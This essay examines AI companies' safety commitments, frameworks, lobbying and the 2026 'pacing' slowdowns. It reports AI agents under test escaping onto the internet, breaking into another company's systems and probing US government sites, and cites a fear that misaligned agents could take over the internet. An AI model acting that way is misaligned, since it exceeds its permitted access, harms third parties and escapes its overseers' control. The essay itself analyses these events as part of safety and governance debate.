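*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple, which had joined last, got 13%.

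These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was only 17%, but companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. Other scoring was generous, with companies that made no images or sound getting full marks for labelling them.

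Executives from all four top scorers had signed the extinction statement, which suggests that companies whose executives signed also made some real effort. Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37%. Their heads had also signed, but both had left before the scoring.

Several companies were late or incomplete in keeping specific promises:

- At Bletchley, four developers agreed to let the British government's new institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
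- In February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 signatories had not met every part of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them.
- xAI published only a draft framework that month and then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version came out in August.
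- Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report.

The Gemini release caused the biggest dispute. Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release (Briefly, *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they also complained that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had tested the model.

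Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had checked its models. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model, so the delay alone did not clearly break it. But the companies had also promised to explain how governments were involved in their testing, and Google had at first declined to do that. The lawmakers' complaint was mostly fair, although it concerned disclosure, not whether Google should have held the model back.

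By December 2025, ten of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul had published a framework, according to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Zhipu and Mistral still had not published one by mid-2026, two years after promising to.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, because those industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have promised much more than they did.

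No company scored more than 50% on the criterion of having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fell short. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest danger level. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest, with a median score of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

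Some companies also weakened their frameworks. In its August version, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed some of its more precise thresholds and began allowing itself to consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses. Stelling and colleagues warned that if every company measures its risk against its rivals', one company's lower standards can weaken everyone else's.

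The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Alibaba got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the institute's two-page summary, no company got more than a D+ in "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity.

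The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its graders included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who had initiated the extinction statement. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but the ranking broadly agrees with the other two studies. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and this finding does not depend on anyone's grading.

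### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to stop until those safeguards were ready.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company's commitments were more binding than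 they were.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the general pledge with two narrower ones. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead.
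- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

In any other situation, Anthropic recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone. It kept the protections it already had. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", implying that, as far as Anthropic knew, no frontier developer had paused alone by February 2026.

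The second pledge is almost exactly the strategy of a lab in an assurance game, and it is hard to trigger because Anthropic has to be confident about every rival at once. The policy's default has changed from restraint, with an exception when others raced, to going ahead unless others are demonstrably careful or far behind.

Anthropic had hoped that its danger thresholds would create agreement about the risks, because once a model crossed one, the company would have evidence to show rivals and governments. But in Anthropic (2026), a post explaining the revision, the company wrote that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but it couldn't show that the danger was high either. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold it had set itself. This resembles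 the experiment in which students failed to prevent a disaster because they didn't know where the threshold lay.

Williams and Freund thought a real pause would have credibly signalled danger and could have prompted others to act. Publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable, and then releasing the model anyway, would not have the same effect. They still judged the change better than keeping a promise Anthropic would probably not have honoured. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it means the old promise was weaker evidence of future restraint than many people had assumed.

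### What anyone held back

Companies did delay or limit some releases for safety reasons. These are the best-known cases from the start of 2023 to May 2026.

| Product | What the company did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, released March 2023) | Spent about six months on testing and safety work after training it | General safety |
| Voicebox, a speech generator (Meta, June 2023) | Published the research but not the model | Misuse |
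| Voice Engine, which imitates voices (OpenAI, March 2024) | Gave access only to a small group of partners | Impersonation |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download (OpenAI, July 2025) | Postponed release by several weeks | Extra tests, because a company can't recall a downloaded model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Gave access to selected organisations instead of the public | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |

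Mythos Preview is the strongest case of restraint, because Anthropic withheld the model from many customers who would have paid for it. OpenAI's postponement in 2025 also counts, though it lasted only weeks. Neither company stopped developing more capable models in the meantime, and no leading lab announced in this period that it had stopped training a frontier model because of the danger.

Some of this caution came before any of the three documents. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before the extinction statement, and Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022. Testing may have become shorter afterwards. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

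Over the same years, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft increased their combined capital spending from about $150 billion in 2023 to about $400 billion in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. They planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to more than $20 billion two years later.

AI capability grew at least as fast. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length was about five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, an hour for the best model in early 2025, and more than ten hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, whatever the signatories of the 2023 documents believed about the danger.

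### What governments did

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. Japan and Singapore had institutes by May 2024, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities, but the British and American ones have no power to stop a release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that any other signatory of the White House commitments was sharing non-public information with the government.

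In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes kept testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the renaming had more to do with the politics of the word "safety" than with changes in their daily work.

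President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025, and soon ordered officials to remove obstacles to American dominance in AI. That December, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The European Union went ahead with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, in which it agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, but this one is backed by a regulator, the European Commission. The Commission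 can fine companies and order models off the market only from August 2026, so by mid-2026 nobody had tested whether it would.

In August 2024, California's legislature also tried to require restraint by passing SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. SB 53 makes companies' promises more binding but doesn't require them to promise a pause.

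### How the signatories' companies lobbied

The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it. Among the companies whose leaders had signed the Center's extinction statement, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken enforcement before any harm had occurred, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who had not signed the statement, supported the bill.

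The companies split further after the veto. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice, though Google complained that the rules could slow AI development. Meta refused to sign.

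In December 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused American AI companies of continuing to lobby "against binding safety standards", The American Bazaar reported. The accusation is fair to OpenAI and Google on SB 1047, but less so to Anthropic. A company can also object to a particular law without rejecting all regulation, and OpenAI consistently said that it preferred federal rules. But by then the federal government was mainly trying to remove rules, so relying on federal rules would in practice have meant having very few.

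This lobbying matters for the assurance game because a law that binds all the labs removes the fear of holding back alone. A lab head who worried about AI but feared rivals should have welcomed one. When OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, they gave rivals less reason to expect restraint from them. Their opposition does not prove that Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis was insincere in 2023, since a state law couldn't bind Chinese labs and this one might have been badly designed.

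### What would have happened without the documents

The best evidence that the documents mattered is when companies published their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says that ministers encouraged companies to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit, and six leading companies did. Google DeepMind published its full framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere published theirs in early February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. It's hard to explain that cluster without the deadline. California and the EU then wrote laws that rely on such frameworks.

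The extinction statement may have helped bring about the summits. Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit about a week after the statement came out. But six days before the statement, Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei to discuss AI's risks, including existential ones, so the British government was already taking up the issue.

One can argue that the declarations and reports had no influence. Anthropic published its policy before Bletchley, and in its 2026 post it claimed that its example had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Wang and colleagues suspected that the earliest White House signatories scored well because their practices already fitted the commitments. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT alone would probably have led governments to set up some kind of testing and companies to write some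 kind of policy.

Both arguments can be partly right, because they concern different companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably have written safety frameworks anyway, perhaps later and with less detail. Companies such as Amazon, G42 and Cohere had shown much less interest in catastrophic risk, and several of them would probably have published nothing without the Seoul deadline. The Bletchley summit also gave Britain and the United States an occasion to set up their institutes quickly.

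There is much less reason to think that the race would have been faster without the three documents. Procedures take time, so some models might have come out days or weeks sooner without them, but no company attributed a longer delay to any of the documents. Warnings about extremely powerful AI may also have encouraged investment by making the potential rewards look bigger, but the success of ChatGPT explains the surge in spending well enough.

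Some critics go further and argue that the procedures helped companies to race. The Midas Project worried that companies were "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through". Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators who believe that companies already regulate themselves may see less need for a law. OpenAI's offer to cooperate voluntarily in exchange for protection from state laws closely fits this concern.

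But the procedures also made it harder for companies to retreat unnoticed. Outsiders could show that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their promises because both companies had published them, and SB 53 now allows California to fine a company for breaking promises it once made voluntarily. If companies wanted the frameworks only as cover, they chose poorly, because the frameworks gave critics a written standard to hold them to. The charge that they were cover is strongest against the pledges to pause, which for more than two years let companies appear ready to stop. The leading companies weakened these pledges as their models approached the levels at which stopping might have been necessary. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

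## The slowdown steps of 2026 and what caused them

Until May 2026, no leading AI company had announced that it was stopping training of a frontier model because of the danger. Between August and November, OpenAI halted some of its training twice and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. Both companies called this pacing, meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both signed the extinction statement three years earlier, so their signatures cannot explain the timing of the slowdown.

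### Restrictions, a statement and a halt

The first limits came from the US government. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration restricted access to several new models in June and July, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. Neither company slowed down voluntarily, but both learned that Washington was willing to hold back a finished product.

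On 4 June, Anthropic published a report warning that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause their frontier research.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A week later, on 28 July, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The statement is only a few paragraphs long but much more specific than the single sentence published in 2023.

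| | Extinction statement, May 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | Researchers, executives and public figures | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| What is the danger? | Extinction, with no cause given | AI that automates AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it |
| What stands in the way? | Not mentioned | Competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone |
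| What did they request? | That the risk be a global priority | Technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier |
| Who should act? | Nobody in particular | The US government, by supporting an international effort |
| What did they promise? | Nothing | Nothing |

The third row shows the most important difference. Like the signatories of 2023, those of 2026 told one another that they were worried, but they added that competition was keeping them from slowing down and that they might want a way to slow down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. He added that the labs should start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved.

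However, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also want an outside authority to make everyone slow down, so the request for tools doesn't show whether a signatory's company would hold back if it merely trusted its rivals to do the same. The signatories were also speaking as employees, and most have no authority over what their companies train. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause now.

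OpenAI slowed down on its own anyway. On 7 August, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

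Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a broader halt, citing both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. The halt covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. In *Slamming on the Brakes*, the Chinese journalist Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped this training for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Some of it had already resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said the halt would affect more distant releases but that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon.

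Rivals learned of the two-week halt only because OpenAI told them, when it was already partly over. This is a practical problem for any lab that wants to hold back only while others do. Altman did not make OpenAI's halt depend on other labs, and wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

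### From Amodei's first essay to his second

By 11 September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slower development, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). Amodei published his own case for a slowdown at almost the same time. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although progress would "still seem fast". He proposed three steps:

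1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support because it was legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

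The first step, placing independent evaluators inside every lab, would not slow anything by itself, but companies would no longer have to rely on a rival's claim that it had stopped a training run. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and called their access the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

On 13 September, Altman publicly backed the idea. He accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). For the first time, the heads of two leading rivals had said within days of each other that development should slow down, whereas in 2023 they had agreed only that the risk deserved priority.

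Twelve days later, OpenAI halted training of its latest models again. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company said it was reviewing several more incidents involving its agents. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

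That week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. In a later essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline for the two governments to report incidents. China had stayed out of both Seoul texts, so a direct channel to Washington was a real advance. But the hotline would carry only reports of incidents, so neither government would learn from it whether the other was about to train a more powerful model.

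Trump rejected a slowdown the same week, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China. Condon wrote that Trump considered fears about AI overblown. A Chinese official could therefore expect the American government to answer the phone after an accident, but had little reason to expect it to slow its companies down. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the declaration they issued there with Vladimir Putin included no point on AI.

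Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that autumn. Amodei wrote that it advocated steps for the whole industry similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord brought competitors together under a president who did not want to slow them down, and both he and the companies could accept checks on the companies.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also said Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails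 in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also paused some model launches and would try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

### What counts as restraint

The steps of 2026 are easier to judge when they are sorted by what they cost.

| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June–July | US government restricts new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Compulsion, so not restraint by the companies |
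| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Words |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows development of Astra | Restraint |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week halt to some training, with its largest run still on hold | Restraint |
| September | Amodei and Altman call for pacing | Words |
| September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | Safety procedure |
| September | United States and China agree on an incident channel | Safety procedure |
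| 25 September | OpenAI halts training of its latest models | Restraint |
| Autumn | Six companies sign the White House accord | Words in support of a safety procedure |
| November | Anthropic postpones pretraining and pauses launches | Restraint |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait as an experiment | A promise of restraint, until there is a model to apply it to |

OpenAI's decision about Astra is especially important because its framework had been only a safety procedure until a model came near the threshold. When several companies could not rule out biological dangers in 2025, they released their models with extra safeguards, but this time OpenAI also slowed development. A written threshold can evidently restrain a company that treats doubt about whether it has crossed the threshold as a reason to stop. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model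 as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the framework. The next model may therefore face a different rule.

Anthropic seems to have gone further than its February policy required. The policy's conditions for delay were a clear lead or demonstrably careful rivals, and neither obviously held in November, when Amodei described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

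Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objected to letting AI companies police themselves. The halts of 2026 partly support his objection, since OpenAI decided when its own would start, which models they would cover and what would count as a sufficient safeguard. Users quoted by Liu complained that the company's safety work was a black box to outsiders. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered if Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose the pause if it were a cover for racing ahead.

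That is a reasonable argument that a company wouldn't lie outright, but it could still describe an ordinary gap between training runs as a slowdown. Evaluators with access to the training schedule could tell which it was. Amodei wrote in November that some had begun work at Anthropic, which makes the company's claims easier to check in future but doesn't commit a company to keeping to a decision to stop.

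### How much time the steps bought

The day after the November essay, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used for the three-lab model, estimated the effect of Anthropic's measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median forecasts.

| Measure | What it would delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
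| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposed for legislation | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

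A six-week pause in pretraining is estimated to delay progress by two or three days because other work continues. Researchers can keep looking for better methods with help from existing models, so the next model starts later but benefits from more research. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

The waiting period is shorter but has a larger effect, because AI now speeds up AI research. A lab that can't use its newest model for two weeks has to keep using the older one, and it faces the same wait with every new model that advances the frontier. These delays can add up, which may be why the later milestone moves by four weeks and the earlier one by two. But the forecasts assume that the wait continues throughout the period, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a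 model, an assumption that Lifland called generous. Each figure is the middle of a wide range.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He may be right for Anthropic, which could lose customers by releasing a model later, even though the delay does little to postpone dangerous AI. But if research continues almost unhindered during the delay, Anthropic also gives up less of its lead than six weeks suggests.

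The first steps were small compared with his own goal. In September he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for safety research. Four weeks is less than a tenth of a year. The AI Futures Project wanted a much longer slowdown because it expected that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thought such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. It favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. Amodei rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

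OpenAI's halts may have gained more or less time than Anthropic's delay. They stopped a later stage of training. The first lasted at least two weeks, and OpenAI set no end date for the second. Harrison Dupré reported that Mia Glaese, who leads safety at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, and compute used for monitoring can't be used to make them more capable.

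### Evidence

OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with it slowing down when it saw something alarming. It slowed Astra within days of the worrying test results. It announced its first training halt within a month of disclosing the Hugging Face incident, and its second within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing new incidents. The halts applied to its newest and most capable models, where a repeat would be most dangerous. The employees' statement had appeared ten days before OpenAI slowed Astra, but a general request for government tools doesn't explain why OpenAI slowed that model in that week.

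Anthropic's delay is harder to trace to any one event. Amodei wrote that no incident at the company, or credible concern about one, had caused it, and that its purpose was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. But in September he had given two reasons for pacing in general. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

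He urged every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Evidence from a single lab can influence the others in this way, partly because it becomes common knowledge. Everyone in the industry had heard about the incident and could assume that their rivals had too. A public declaration creates the same kind of shared awareness, but the incident also gave people a reason to raise their estimates of the danger.

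Amodei's account of 2023 is the best evidence that warnings alone had not been enough. He later wrote of that year's pause letter that slowing down "made little sense", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared doing such research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two months after the letter, he signed the extinction statement. If his account is right, he considered reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but saw no use in a delay.

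This exposes a weakness in the two-lab example, which assumes that catastrophe cannot happen if both labs hold back. If holding back only postponed the catastrophe without making it less likely, each lab would gain little from a delay and would have no reason to hold back, even if it were certain that its rival would. Trust between the labs would not have helped until they had some use for the extra time.

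Amodei gave this explanation three years later, though, and it suits a company that spent those years building more capable models. He also argued in 2026 that pacing would give society time to debate how to use AI. That benefit did not require powerful models to study, and governments could also have used the time in 2023. His explanation is therefore more convincing for technical research than for slowing down as a whole.

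### Money and government

The commercial explanation is based on timing. Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown came days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading. Critics had also suspected that the extinction statement was marketing.

A general slowdown would also favour whichever company was ahead. By August, Anthropic had told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Its second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion, compared with a reported $6.7 billion at OpenAI. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would keep its lead for longer. Amodei said openly that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

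OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its operating loss had reportedly grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. A company in that position loses more than most by slowing down, which makes its halt more credible as restraint. But it may also want a respectable excuse for delays it would have had anyway. Some of the sceptics in Liu's report suspected marketing, and one worried that "paused for safety" would become labs' standard explanation for a training run that had gone badly.

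Commercial interest explains the essays and calls better than the halts. A company gives up little by asking everyone to slow down, and a market leader might do it for profit. But a company that wanted only publicity would hardly need to hold back its largest planned training run, and OpenAI had already admitted to an embarrassing security failure that gave it a real reason to do so. Commercial interest is harder to rule out for Anthropic's six-week delay, which was short, came without an incident and has not been independently verified.

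Government pressure was real but pushed in several directions. The restrictions of June and July had cost both companies sales, and a company expecting more might prefer to show that it could restrain itself. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) linked the August halt to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. In November, Lotz noted that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that Anthropic's six weeks would end about when the new Congress took its seats.

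On the other hand, the president was telling companies not to slow down. His administration had restricted who could use finished models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed training. A company that only wanted to avoid new rules would also probably not have asked for the law Amodei described, which would let the government block both the training and the release of a frontier model. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws. Anthropic may have hoped to influence legislation it expected anyway, but that would explain the essay better than the delay.

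### What the public statements added

The slowdown took its name from the employees' statement. OpenAI put "pacing" in the title of its August announcement, three weeks after the statement. Amodei linked to the statement when he introduced his plan for "pacing the frontier", and used that phrase in the titles of both essays. A shared name is useful when companies want to discuss something that each could define in its own favour, but the meaning of this one was not settled. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed, while Amodei emphasised giving companies and evaluators enough time to make models safe.

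It is harder to show that the statement changed anyone's mind. Amodei signed it, but his company had called for a slowdown nearly eight weeks earlier. When he borrowed its title in September, he was quoting a text that already expressed his view. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer also signed, so their company's leadership may have been moving in the same direction before July. As with Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, the signatories may have been recording a change that had already begun.

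The statement could still have helped by letting each company's leaders see how many people at the others wanted a way to slow down. Within seven weeks, Altman and Amodei were both publicly calling for pacing. Executives who fear looking weak or disloyal to investors would find it easier to do so once more than a thousand colleagues and competitors had said something similar. This effect is plausible, but the Hugging Face incident happened at almost the same time and would also have made such calls easier. Nobody asked the executives before and after the statement what they thought their rivals believed.

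OpenAI said that it was acting alone, and Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on anyone else's. This looks different from what the assurance game suggests, which is that public statements would make each lab confident that its rivals would hold back, and it would then hold back too. In the two-lab example, a lab needed to be 71% sure of its rival. Amodei's second step, an agreement among companies, was still a proposal at the end of November.

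A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested an explanation that fits the game better. By November, OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems, and Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind because American labs had made their models harder to copy, so Anthropic could delay without losing much of its position. This is only an outsider's guess, and Amodei gave a different reason. If it is right, Anthropic was responding to what its rivals had done or could do, and it learned more from the halts that had delayed OpenAI than from anyone's signature.

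The Race to the Top, Amodei's term for competition over safety, is a broader form of the same idea. He argued that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers push other companies to copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that this can happen but objected that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by staying at the front. The delay is a small test of which influence is stronger. If it leads OpenAI or another rival to postpone a training run without an incident of its own, it will have had an effect that the 2023 signatures did not.
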